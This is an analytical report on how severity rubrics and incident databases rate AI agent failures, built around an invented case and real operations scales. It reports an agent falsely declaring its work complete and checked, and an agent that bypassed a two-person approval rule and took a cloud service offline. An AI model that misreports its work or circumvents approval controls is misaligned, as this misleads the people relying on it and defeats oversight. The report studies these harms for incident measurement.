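# What Severity Rubrics for AI Agent Incidents Leave Out

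## What a severity rubric does, and four losses to test it on

A severity rubric is a written rule that assigns an incident a level of seriousness. Software companies use rubrics to decide whether a failure justifies waking an engineer at night, legislators write them into reporting laws, and researchers use them to sort the accidents they collect. All of these people now have a new kind of failure to rate, because AI agents make mistakes that often look small from outside. An agent might do the wrong job, for example, and people then spend an afternoon repairing the result, miss a due date, and check the agent's work more closely afterwards. Whether a rubric covers any of this depends on what its writers counted as an incident, which harms they listed, and how low they set the bottom level.

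### Agents, incidents and near misses

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts toward a goal a person has set. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists producing research reports, making purchases online and developing software among the typical tasks. Vendors use the word "agent" loosely, so the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI incidents, classifies systems by their behavior. Its editors apply the tag "AI agent systems" only when there is evidence of consequential, multi-step work through tools, permissions or delegated authority, so access to a tool is not enough. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives deleting files, changing an account and sending messages as examples of such work.

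An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though people disagree about whether the harm must actually have happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The AIID also includes near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between incidents and hazards among the field's unsettled questions.

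Whether Atherton and McGregor count a near miss as near harm depends on what stopped the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, they count it. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard worked. Older safety fields deliberately collect data on near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the Basel II banking rules, which treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, and the international aviation rules, which require near-miss investigations under a no-blame principle.

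Whether a catalog admits near misses can change its size considerably. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows 100 incidents that annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, classified under an early taxonomy. They marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. A catalog limited to realized harm would include 41 of these cases, and admitting near misses would raise the total to 56, over a third more. The 44 unclear cases could push either total much higher, so in this sample thin evidence affects the count more than the definition does.

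### From harm to level

Most severity rubrics start from a harm taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories such as injury, financial loss or property damage. Adding ordered levels and thresholds turns the taxonomy into a severity rubric. A threshold is the amount of harm at which an incident moves up a level or becomes reportable.

The early AI Incident Database scale, for example, defines five levels of harm. "Negligible" harm means "minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied". "Minor" means limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties. "Moderate" covers injuries short of death and material effects on financial, property, social or political interests. "Severe" applies when a small number of people die or suffer grave injury, or when disruption is regional or national. "Critical" is for many deaths or serious disruption of a country or the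 world. Every level above "negligible" also includes harm that nearly occurred, so a near miss can rate "severe". The annotators rated 46 of the 100 incidents "negligible", a level that doesn't distinguish losing a minute from losing a morning.

An incident often does several kinds of harm at once, so the rubric needs a rule for combining them. A common rule is to use the level of the worst single harm. FIPS 199, a US federal computer security standard, applies this rule to information systems rather than incidents. According to Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* page, the standard rates the risk to confidentiality, integrity and availability separately as low, moderate or high, then takes the highest of the three. Route Fifty's *NIST completes new security standard* (2003) describes the same rule for a system that holds several kinds of data, in which one high-impact kind makes the whole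 system high-impact. In symbols, the overall level is max(*l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₙ), where each *l* is the level for one kind of harm.

The rule makes sense for a rater who fears overlooking one grave harm among several trivial ones, but it ignores how widely the harm is spread. Three moderate ratings give the same result as one moderate and two lows, and an incident that does a little damage in every category is still rated low overall.

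### Severity, frequency and priority

Severity is how bad an event was. Likelihood is the chance that an event of that kind will happen, frequency is how often it does happen, and priority is the order in which people deal with it. People confuse these terms in practice because, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, organizations assign severity levels partly to route alerts to the right response process. A severity level used this way works as a priority. But a mild failure that recurs every night may deserve attention before a severe one whose cause is gone. Severity is also only one way to describe a harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) takes it as the main dimension from an OECD list that also includes scope, geographic scale, tangibility and quantifiability.

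The frequency of harm should be measured relative to use. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents mixes how readily people notice and report them, how much use there is (which they call "exposure"), and how often harm occurs per unit of use. If harm doubles while use of an agent triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, although things will look worse from the incident list.

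Levels only rank incidents, so adding or averaging them produces meaningless results, which matters a great deal for small losses. Suppose one team has two incidents, at levels 1 and 4, and another has two at level 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second team seems to have had the worse month. But no rubric of this kind fixes the distance between levels. If we renumber the same five levels as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, their order stays the same, but the averages become 5.5 and 3, and the first team looks worse. We can still count the incidents at each level or report the highest level. Hours and dollars can be added, but a loss in hours can't be once a rater converts it into a level.

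### The overnight task

In an invented case, a team of five asks an agent on Thursday evening to assemble the exhibits for a license application due at 5 p.m. on Friday. The agent opens the wrong folder and works through the night on last year's application. At six in the morning it posts a status message that the exhibits are complete and checked. The team spends the morning on an index, a cover letter and cross-references that all depend on those exhibits. At noon someone notices the dates. The morning's work is useless, and the team spends the afternoon starting again and files on Monday. The licensing office closed its review round on Friday, and the next one opens in three months. For the following month, somebody checks all of the agent's output by hand.

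Nobody suffers an injury, no data leaks, every server stays up. The team has still had four kinds of trouble.

Lost time is the time people spend waiting for, checking, repairing or redoing an agent's work. It is measured in person-hours, so if five people each lose eight hours, the loss is 40 person-hours. The hours the agent itself spent working overnight don't count, and neither does checking that the team would have done anyway.

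When an agent's failure causes a missed deadline, the rubric needs two entries, one for the days of delay and one for what was lost because of it. This application was three days late, and the team lost three months as a result. If the office had been more lenient, the team might have lost nothing.

Fabricated guidance means instructions, policies, facts or status reports that an agent invents and presents as real. A sensible unit is the number of people who acted on it, here five, because counting everyone who saw the message would overstate the damage. Atherton and McGregor similarly say that a chatbot's wrong answer is usually a product error, not an incident, if no one relies on it.

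Eroded trust means that people are less willing to rely on an agent or its operator. Researchers can survey people about it, but firmer evidence comes from changes in behavior, such as using the agent less, giving it easier jobs or checking it more often. The month of checking by hand is one such change.

Of these four losses, fabricated guidance is a cause of harm, while lost time, missed deadlines and eroded trust are effects. The false status message produced the wasted morning, so recording the message as one harm and the morning's 20 person-hours as another would count the same damage twice. A harm taxonomy without a category for fabrication therefore isn't necessarily defective, provided the record has somewhere else to put causes. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with US securities filings, separates the two in its codebook.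 It lists "False or misleading information" as a type of risk and records the damage that followed in a separate field.

Loss of trust needs more careful treatment, because it can be the correct response. If an agent botches its work one night in five, checking all of its output is prudent, and the earlier confidence was the mistake. A fall in trust is clearly a loss when people rely on the agent less than its record warrants and give up useful work. When they only check more, the loss is in person-hours and belongs under lost time. Lost trust also differs from damage to a company's reputation, which many rubrics do list. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 951 incidents involving a type of risk that the responsible companies had disclosed to investors. For 365 of them, the relevant passages mentioned only harm to the company itself, such as fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.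 A reputation field limited to such harm would leave out the five people who no longer believe a status message.

### Five ways a loss drops out

The overnight task can disappear from a record at five points. It helps to distinguish them because each needs a different fix, and fixing one may achieve nothing while another remains. For example, a new category for lost time is useless if nobody records the hours.

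An event is omitted by scope when it does not count as an incident at all. The AIID's editors look for harm beyond what Atherton and McGregor call "ordinary friction", and by default they exclude routine downtime and customer inconvenience without meaningful downstream effects. The overnight task might qualify because of the missed review round, since Atherton and McGregor's guide accepts even a corrected filing as possible harm. Without the missed round, the wasted Friday probably wouldn't count. The database also relies on public sources, and this team has told no one. There is a reason to leave such events out, since Atherton and McGregor also warn firmly against a bar so low that every software defect becomes an incident.

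Even if the event counts, a rubric can leave out the loss through an omission by category, which occurs when no listed harm fits what people lost. Allmendinger and colleagues take their harm types from the OECD: physical injury, death, psychological, reputational, economic or property, human or fundamental rights, public interest, environmental and "other". A coder would have to put the 40 hours under economic harm or "other", and later readers couldn't tell that the loss was hours. The same happens with real cases. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an automated collection drawn from news reports, listed a law professor whose AI assistant had deleted a year of lecture notes. He got the files back, and the harm is labelled "Economic/Property". Long airport queues after failures in Europe's biometric border system appear under "Public interest". Time was presumably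 much of what people lost in both cases, but neither label records it.

In an omission by threshold, the rubric has a category for the loss, but the loss falls below the category's lowest meaningful level. On the early CSET scale, a rater could fairly call one spoiled working day a minor, easily remedied expense and choose "negligible". The three-month delay is harder to dismiss, and two careful raters could disagree about it if one rated the day and the other rated its consequences.

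A loss can also be missing from the data. The field for it exists but stays empty because no one on the team logged the hours or priced the delay. The same CSET taxonomy has a field for total financial cost, which annotators fill in only if a source reports a figure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 agent-related records, leaves financial-loss bands out of its analysis because coverage was too thin. An empty field misleads readers only if they take it for a zero. Mengesha and colleagues list treating sparse data as absence of harm among the basic problems with incident counts.

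An omission by aggregation can happen even when every record is complete and every rating is right. Suppose the same agent makes the same mistake for 300 teams, and together they lose 12,000 person-hours, roughly six years of one person's full-time work. The records show 300 incidents at the lowest level, the worst-harm rule returns the lowest level for the whole set, and nobody can add the levels to get a higher one. This is diffuse harm, which is small in each event but large in total.

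Incident collections handle this kind of loss awkwardly. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor file aggregate studies as "issues", outside the incident count, unless a study identifies particular events. When discussing service outages, they also tell editors not to let scale substitute for harm. This guards reasonably against headlines about thousands of user complaints, but it means the 300 teams' losses would count only if someone documented them case by case. Journalists are unlikely to do so. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from press reports over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones.

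Even when the press reports a widespread harm, the number of AIID entries is a poor guide to its size. The same researchers searched the AIID for conversations in which AI systems had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found twelve entries for 2025. Three of these were composite accounts covering many users, and the twelve together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations.

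## Severity levels in software operations

A company that runs an online service can find its own failures without relying on journalists. Its monitors log every failed request, customers open support tickets, and an on-call engineer has to decide within minutes how bad the problem is. Operations teams were rating failures this way long before AI agents, so their scales are an obvious choice for a company whose agent has just gone wrong.

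Google calls this work site reliability engineering (SRE). Its engineers don't aim for perfect reliability, because each further improvement costs more and users soon stop noticing. As Google's *Embracing Risk* explains, someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one. Teams therefore decide how much failure is acceptable and put the remaining effort into new features. They give each incident a severity level and track total failures over weeks against an error budget.

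### How responders choose a level

PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, defines five levels in its *Severity Levels*, with SEV-1 the most severe. SEV-1 covers a critical failure affecting many customers, a security flaw that exposes customer data, or a severe impairment that has lasted long enough to breach the company's service contract. For a SEV-1, responders call in an incident commander, tell executives and notify the public. SEV-2 covers critical problems that stop many customers from using the product. SEV-3 covers partial failures that affect a minority of customers and problems that look likely to grow, and the team that owns the service gets an urgent page. SEV-4 covers delays, failed background jobs and similar faults that don't stop customers from working. SEV-5 covers cosmetic bugs, which get a ticket. Responders who can't decide between two levels choose the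 more severe one and discuss the classification after the incident.

Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work, defines three severity levels in *Responding to an incident*. Severity 1 means that a service is down for all customers, customer data is lost, or someone has breached confidentiality. Severity 2 means that a service is down for some customers or a core function works badly. Severity 3 is a minor inconvenience with a workaround, or a loss of performance that leaves the product usable. Atlassian wakes staff for severity 1 and 2 incidents but leaves severity 3 incidents until business hours.

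On both scales, the level depends mainly on how many customers can't use the product and whether data has leaked or disappeared. Duration plays a small part, and PagerDuty mentions it only at SEV-1, through the contract. Atlassian records when the impact started, was detected and ended, and calculates recovery time from these, but doesn't use the result to set the severity level. Atlassian's level does take into account how much of the responders' time the repair will take, but not how many hours customers lose.

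There is a good practical reason to leave duration out of severity levels, since responders choose a level at the start, when nobody knows how long the trouble will last. Google's engineers consider duration later. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes a team that declares an incident if the repair needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated analysis hasn't solved the problem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists a long resolution time among the usual reasons for writing a postmortem, a written analysis of what went wrong. A minor fault that drags on can therefore get more attention without anyone changing its level.

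Reputation can affect an incident's priority instead. In Atlassian's *Understanding incident severity levels*, a typo in a homepage headline has low severity because the site still works, but the company may fix it quickly because it looks bad. A crash that affects only 0.05% of users may have to wait despite its high severity. Atlassian relies mainly on priority when deciding what to do, so a low-severity problem can still get attention, but somebody has to notice it and argue for fixing it.

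The overnight task from the previous section would rank low on these scales. The agent's service was running, no data leaked, and the team had a workaround because they could redo the exhibits by hand. Atlassian's responders would have little reason to rate it above severity 3. PagerDuty advises companies to define their levels by the percentage of users or accounts affected, and five people in a customer base of 10,000 are 0.05%, the same share as in Atlassian's example of a crash that can wait. The missed deadline doesn't raise the rating either. Atlassian does ask whether an outage at 3 a.m. deserves the same level as one at peak time, but it is concerned with how many people are using the service. A team with an application due that day might find the 3 a.m. outage much worse.

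Suppose instead that the agent's false status message had led someone to send confidential exhibits to the wrong office. The incident would be severity 1 at Atlassian because it breached confidentiality. The false message is the same in both versions, and the level differs only because of what the message caused. This is reasonable for a scale that measures effects, but engineers who read only about serious incidents will miss fabrications that waste a day without exposing data.

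### The error budget

An error budget starts from a measurement of how well the service is doing, usually the number of good events divided by the number of all events. The team sets a target for this ratio, called a service level objective (SLO). The error budget is whatever the target leaves over:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × total time or total requests

A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or 43.2 minutes. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) gives the same figure in its table of allowed downtime. A target of 99.99% cuts it to 4.32 minutes. Google usually counts requests instead of minutes, because some part of a global service is nearly always up. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% target receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so its error budget is 3,000 failed requests.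 An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of that budget.

Teams agree in advance on what happens when a service exceeds its error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the rules for an imaginary game. If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team stops all releases except security fixes and top-priority repairs. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a postmortem that includes at least one top-priority repair. If one class of outages uses more than 20% over a quarter, the team must also make it a top priority in the next quarter's plan. For a service with an error budget of 43.2 minutes, 20% is less than nine minutes of complete failure.

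That last rule works because failed requests, unlike severity levels, can be added up. In one of Google's examples, a database server fails and causes 72,000 errors, about 65% of a four-week budget. A bad software release causes 14,066 errors, about 13%. A ranking of single incidents would put the server failure first. But the server has failed once in five years, while bad releases happen two or three times a year, so on average the releases use up at least about twice as much budget per year. Google concludes that fixing the release process is the better investment.

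An error budget is therefore a good tool for diffuse harm, as long as engineers count the harm as failure to begin with.

### Prompt and wrong

Whether they do depends on the measurement. Google's worked example of a web service uses the HTTP status code, the number a server returns with each response. Responses with codes from 500 to 599, which report a server fault, count as failures, and all others count as successes. The message that the exhibits were complete and checked would count as a success because the server delivered it without a fault. It would probably meet a target for speed too, so an agent could give prompt, false answers all month without using any of its 43.2 minutes.

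Google's engineers suggest measuring the correctness of data pipelines, which take in records and produce new ones, as the share of records that come out with the right value. A team can feed in data whose correct output it already knows and count the matches, or it can work out the right answers for a sample by another method and compare them with the pipeline's output.

Both methods can be applied to agents, with difficulties. Test tasks with known answers only catch mistakes that the tests make possible. An agent that tends to pick the wrong folder will pass if every test has only one folder. Working out the answer independently is more reliable, but for many office tasks a person has to redo the job, which uses up the hours the agent was supposed to save. Google warns that its own version will probably be expensive, so it recommends checking a sample.

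Measuring correctness can determine whether failures require a postmortem. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a month and 300 of them end like the overnight task, one for each of the 300 teams in the earlier example. If engineers measure only availability, these tasks use none of the error budget. If they count a botched task as a failure against a 99.9% target, the budget is 1,000 tasks and the 300 use 30% of it. Thurgood's policy would then require a postmortem if the engineers treated the repeated mistake as one incident, even though each of the 300 failures would still be at the lowest severity level.

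The choice of unit matters just as much. If each task takes 200 calls to the underlying model and engineers count calls instead of tasks, the budget grows to 200,000 failures. The 300 false status messages then use 0.15% of it, too little for anyone to investigate. The natural unit for an agent is the finished task. Google recommends writing targets around what users are trying to do, such as completing a purchase, but acknowledges that it can be extremely hard to tell from logs whether they succeeded.

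Google suggests that a team with no other information can base its starting target on current performance. In the game example, it rounds a measured success rate of 97.123% down to a target of 97%. An agent that fails one task in five would get a starting target of 80%, so its usual failures would fit inside the budget. A team relying on the budget would notice if the agent got worse, but could miss that it had performed badly from the start. As a safeguard, Google says product managers must agree that the target is good enough for users.

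Google deliberately left trust out of how it measures failures. *Embracing Risk* lists loss of trust among the possible effects of a failure, along with lost revenue, damage to the brand and bad press. Because some of these are very hard to measure, Google concentrates on unplanned downtime, which keeps the problem tractable across many kinds of systems. Engineers can still act on trust in obvious cases. If an address book fails to show profile pictures, they fix it quickly. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, the risk to users' trust justifies taking the whole service down. In *Incident Management Guide*, another Google document, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues also name eroded trust as a result of recurring outages.

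Downtime is a fair measure of lost trust when outages are mostly what causes it. When a search engine doesn't load, users' annoyance is roughly in line with the measured downtime. With an agent, people may lose more trust over a confident false report than over an hour's outage, because after an outage they know the work isn't done.

Google describes how to find such gaps by comparing the number of support tickets each day with the error budget lost that day. In one of its graphs, the two generally rise together, but on one day customers opened 40 tickets and the service lost no budget. Google treats such a mismatch as a strong sign that the team is measuring too little. Similarly, Thurgood's policy requires a team to work on reliability if miscategorized errors would have broken the target. A false status message counted as a success fits that description. An operations team could therefore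 include fabricated guidance in its error budget without a new kind of rubric, but someone would first have to find the false messages.

### Weeks of worse answers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, has twice described long periods in which its products kept running but produced worse results.

In 2025 one bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of responses from the model Claude Sonnet 4 between August 5 and September 4. Another affected Sonnet 4 and two other models from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first bug began. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the trouble at first looked like normal variation in performance but came from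 three separate faults. The status page doesn't give the exact percentage of responses the first bug affected. If it was 1% for a month, and engineers had counted every degraded response as a failure, that bug alone would have used ten times the error budget for a 99.9% target.

The 2026 case involved an agent more directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7 after users objected. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working but lost its record of why it had chosen each step. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd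 tools until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 the company added an instruction to write shorter messages, which made the coding worse, and removed it four days later.

The March 4 change is hard to rate with an operations rubric because nothing had broken. In Anthropic's tests, the new setting gave slightly less intelligent results but much shorter waits on most tasks, so an engineer watching response times would have recorded an improvement. Anthropic made this tradeoff deliberately and told users about it in the program.

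The other two changes were plainly mistakes, but hard to catch. The March 26 bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic had tested the April 16 instruction for weeks without seeing a problem, but one evaluation in a broader set it ran later showed a 3% drop. At first, neither the evaluations nor internal use reproduced what customers were describing, and Anthropic credits users' reports with leading it to the faults.

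Other providers also depend on people to notice problems. Yan and colleagues (2025) studied production incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite this result as evidence of gaps in monitoring. The figure covers only reported incidents, so it leaves out any loss that each customer takes for bad luck. Monitors therefore probably miss a larger share than 38.3%.

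Most people could still use Claude Code during the 2026 episode, which fits Atlassian's example of severity 3, a loss of performance that leaves the product usable. PagerDuty's scale would also allow SEV-3, for a partial loss of function. But if the contract promised a certain quality and not just availability, a rater who thought the impairment severe could argue for SEV-1 by pointing to its length, nearly seven weeks from the first change to the last fix.

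Customers were harsher. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had canceled subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". After Anthropic explained the faults, one user wrote that they didn't trust it had fixed them all. A few vocal users' accounts don't show how many people left, but a cancellation is stronger evidence of eroded trust than a complaint. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which compensated them for some of what they had paid for, but it didn't estimate how many hours they had lost.

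### Microsoft's scale for agents

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, software for controlling what agents may do, includes an operations rubric written specifically for agents. The rubric, *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, has four levels.

| Level | Definition | Respond within | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, critical | The agent has harmed or is harming people or systems | 1 hour | Unauthorized payments, leaked personal data, discriminatory decisions |
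| P1, high | The agent got around a policy and could cause harm | 4 hours | A kill switch that fails, a successful attack through hidden instructions |
| P2, medium | The agent behaves oddly, with no confirmed harm | 24 hours | Unexpected use of tools, gaps in the audit log |
| P3, low | A configuration fault with no effect on users | 1 week | A badly written policy rule, missing documentation |

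For a P0 incident, responders immediately stop the agent, cut it off from the network and preserve its logs. For P2 and P3 incidents, they open a tracking issue and schedule the repair for the next round of work.

The levels separate harm that has happened from harm that might happen, and both from faults that have hurt nobody. They don't grade harm by size, so the scale has no place for a small confirmed harm. The definition of P0, read literally, covers a wasted working day as harm to people, so responders should shut the agent down within the hour. But the examples at P0 are far more serious, and a sensible rater who looked at them would probably choose P2, even though P2 requires that there be no confirmed harm.

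Microsoft also assigns each incident one of nine categories, most of which describe a failure of control, such as an attacker taking over the agent, the agent acting without authority, a data leak, or a policy failure. In the overnight task, the agent had permission to open both folders and broke no rule. The nearest category might be "resource abuse", but that is for an agent that consumes too many resources itself, and it wouldn't naturally cover the 40 hours that five people lost.

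Missed deadlines have no category. Microsoft's postmortem template has a field for duration and an open field for impact, so a conscientious writer could record the three-day delay and the lost review round. But the duration field sits beside the times of detection, containment and repair, and would mislead anyone who took it for the size of the loss. Even if an agent posts a false message in a second and engineers fix the cause in an hour, the team can lose three months.

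Fabricated guidance has no category either. "Audit failure" means that the agent's activity log is damaged or incomplete, and the log of the overnight task could be complete and undamaged. It would probably show which folder the agent had opened, so Microsoft's rules on keeping evidence are more useful here than its severity levels. Anyone who compared the status message with the log on Friday morning could have caught the mistake before the team started work.

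The "trust failure" category is the most likely to mislead. In Microsoft's scheme, it covers failures to verify an agent's identity or to score how far other software should trust it. A falling trust score is one of the P2 examples. This score doesn't measure people's confidence in the agent, which can collapse while the score stays high. That could happen in the overnight task, because the agent proved its identity and stayed within its permissions.

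These gaps follow from the toolkit's purpose, which is to enforce rules about what agents may do. Responders use its incident scale to decide what to do when a rule fails or someone suffers serious harm. A company that adopted it as its only record of agent failures would have good data on breaches of control and very little on bad work. The company would also need to check the legal references, because Microsoft places the duty to report serious incidents in Article 62 of the EU AI Act, while Sidhu and colleagues correctly place it in Article 73.

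### A thirteen-hour outage

Operations scales work much better when an agent takes a service down. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Amazon in 2025. By the paper's account, the company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated access. Kiro bypassed the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system, and took a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours.

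People can reasonably disagree about whether to blame the agent or those who set up its access. The answer matters a great deal for the repair, because better permissions might have prevented the outage whatever the agent decided to do. It doesn't affect the severity level on PagerDuty's or Atlassian's scale, where the level depends on the outage. At Atlassian, a service that is down for some customers is severity 2, and one that is down for all of them is severity 1. If Kiro had bypassed the approval rule and the change had worked, customers would have noticed nothing, and responders would have had no reason to act under either scale. On Microsoft's scale, the bypass alone would be P1, and the outage raises it to P0.

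The thirteen-hour outage counts for more in an error budget than in a severity level, but how much more depends on whose requests engineers include. For a customer in the affected region, the outage lasts 780 minutes, about 18 times the monthly allowance of a service with a 99.9% target. If the region handles 2% of the service's requests worldwide, the outage causes about 0.036% of the month's requests to fail. That is 36% of the budget, so the service as a whole still meets its target. Thurgood's policy would then require a postmortem but wouldn't stop releases.

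Neither calculation includes what the customers were doing. Some may have lost a working day and others may not have noticed, but a failed request looks the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues point out that the people cut off from the service had never dealt with the agent. They had no output or status messages from it, so they could not have checked its work more carefully, as the team in the overnight task did for a month.

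## The MIT AI Incident Tracker's harm scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates other people's failures afterwards, from public reports, whereas operations teams rate their own, usually while the failures are still happening. The Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the project's main page, puts their number at 1,600. A language model scores each incident for every kind of harm on a fixed list. The list is much broader than an operations scale and includes discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms, so it might also cover the losses that operations scales miss.

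### From CSET's framework to thirteen categories

The list comes from a framework that CSET published in July 2023. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements for an AI harm: someone or something that suffers, a harm that happened or reasonably could have, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behavior and the harm. The link is direct if the harm would not have occurred had the system behaved differently. The overnight task passes this test because the team would have filed on Friday without the agent's mistake.

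Hoffmann and Frase then divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can observe it, verify it later and say definitely whether it happened. They suggest five categories, which cover people's health and safety, money, property, infrastructure and the environment. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly, although its effects often can. Its suggested categories are detrimental content, differential treatment, and violations of privacy, of human or civil rights, and of democratic norms. They separate the two because people agree much more readily about tangible harm. One of their difficult cases is a Scottish soccer club whose AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the result a disappointment, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

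The framework includes lost time and eroded trust only as options. Hoffmann and Frase suggest that a vehicle depot using AI to prioritize repairs could add lost time as a separate tangible harm. They note that delay often implies financial loss and can sometimes be counted as such, but that it can also cause non-monetary harm, for example when vehicles aren't ready for a mission. They list loss of trust as an intangible harm, along with damage to a company's reputation. When CSET adapted the framework for the AIID, it gave neither lost time nor loss of trust a category. It chose its intangible categories partly because annotators could judge them with enough certainty from published reports, which would probably have been difficult for loss of trust.

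The 2023 framework has no severity levels. CSET's first taxonomy for the AIID had rated overall severity on five levels, but Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread (how widely a harm reaches) for a later version. They expected the two together to show a harm's aggregate impact.

Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, supplied the levels. Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) describes a tool that rates each incident in the ten categories that Hoffmann and Frase suggested. The tool does not rate spread separately. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. These additions are recent, since the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) still describes ten types of harm. None of the thirteen categories covers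 lost time, missed deadlines or eroded trust.

### The thresholds

A survey of AI experts used a version of the same scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at each level within five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, published the full definitions for all ten original categories. Four of them show how the levels work:

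| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm | Toxic or malicious content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or under $10,000 | None to minor injuries | None to moderately offensive | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Highly offensive content, up to harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
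| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties | Targeted harassment, up to incitement to violence affecting thousands | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Coordinated attacks, up to mass radicalization | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion or more | Over 1 million deaths | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

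Property damage has the same dollar thresholds as financial loss.

The survey's figures are probably a good guide to the tracker's, at least at the lower levels. Saeri and colleagues adapted their scale from CSET and Mylius, and they describe only one change to the dollar amounts. In a pilot, they found that $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophic loss, because estimates of current damage already exceeded it. They raised it to $100 billion without moving the top of level 4, so a loss of $40 billion has no level. The tracker may have changed its figures when it added categories, but a change at the top wouldn't affect the rating for a team that lost a few days.

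Each financial level from 2 to 4 covers a hundredfold range. For a loss of *L* dollars between $10,000 and $10 billion, the rule amounts to:

level = 2 + ⌊(log₁₀ *L* − 4) / 2⌋

The brackets round losses down, so a loss of $10,000 and a loss of $900,000 receive the same level. This makes sense for comparing a billing error with a market crash, since a scale with equal steps would need too many levels to cover both. But it leaves very little detail at the bottom of the scale, where most office mistakes belong.

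Mylius says that a level in one category isn't equivalent to the same level in another. Saeri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own scale, suggesting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, although both are level 5. They still told experts to use the highest level when a risk could do several kinds of harm. The tracker also lets users sort incidents by "highest rating in any category", as the MIT AI Risk Initiative shows in its timeline. This is also the worst-harm rule, and it relies on a comparison between categories that Mylius doesn't claim to have made.

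### Forty hours, a thousand times

Five people lost a total of 40 hours to the overnight task. At $100 an hour, that is $4,000, which is level 1. The incident would have reached level 2 if the team had lost 100 hours.

A strict rater might not count the staff hours as financial loss. The category covers *direct* loss, and the company would have paid the same salaries if the agent had done the job properly. For its AIID taxonomy, CSET defined financial loss as being unable to keep, have or get something monetary, which fits a lost fee much better than lost staff time. The score is the same either way, because no loss and a $4,000 loss are both level 1.

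The missed deadline is more likely to get a higher score. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes how the tracker rates each category separately for direct harm, indirect harm that follows from the incident, and harm that the model infers from the description. If the license would have earned the company $20,000 during the three-month delay, a rater could give the incident level 2 for indirect financial harm. But a published report would have to mention that income, or at least describe the business well enough for the model to infer it. A user who sorted incidents by direct harm would still see level 1.

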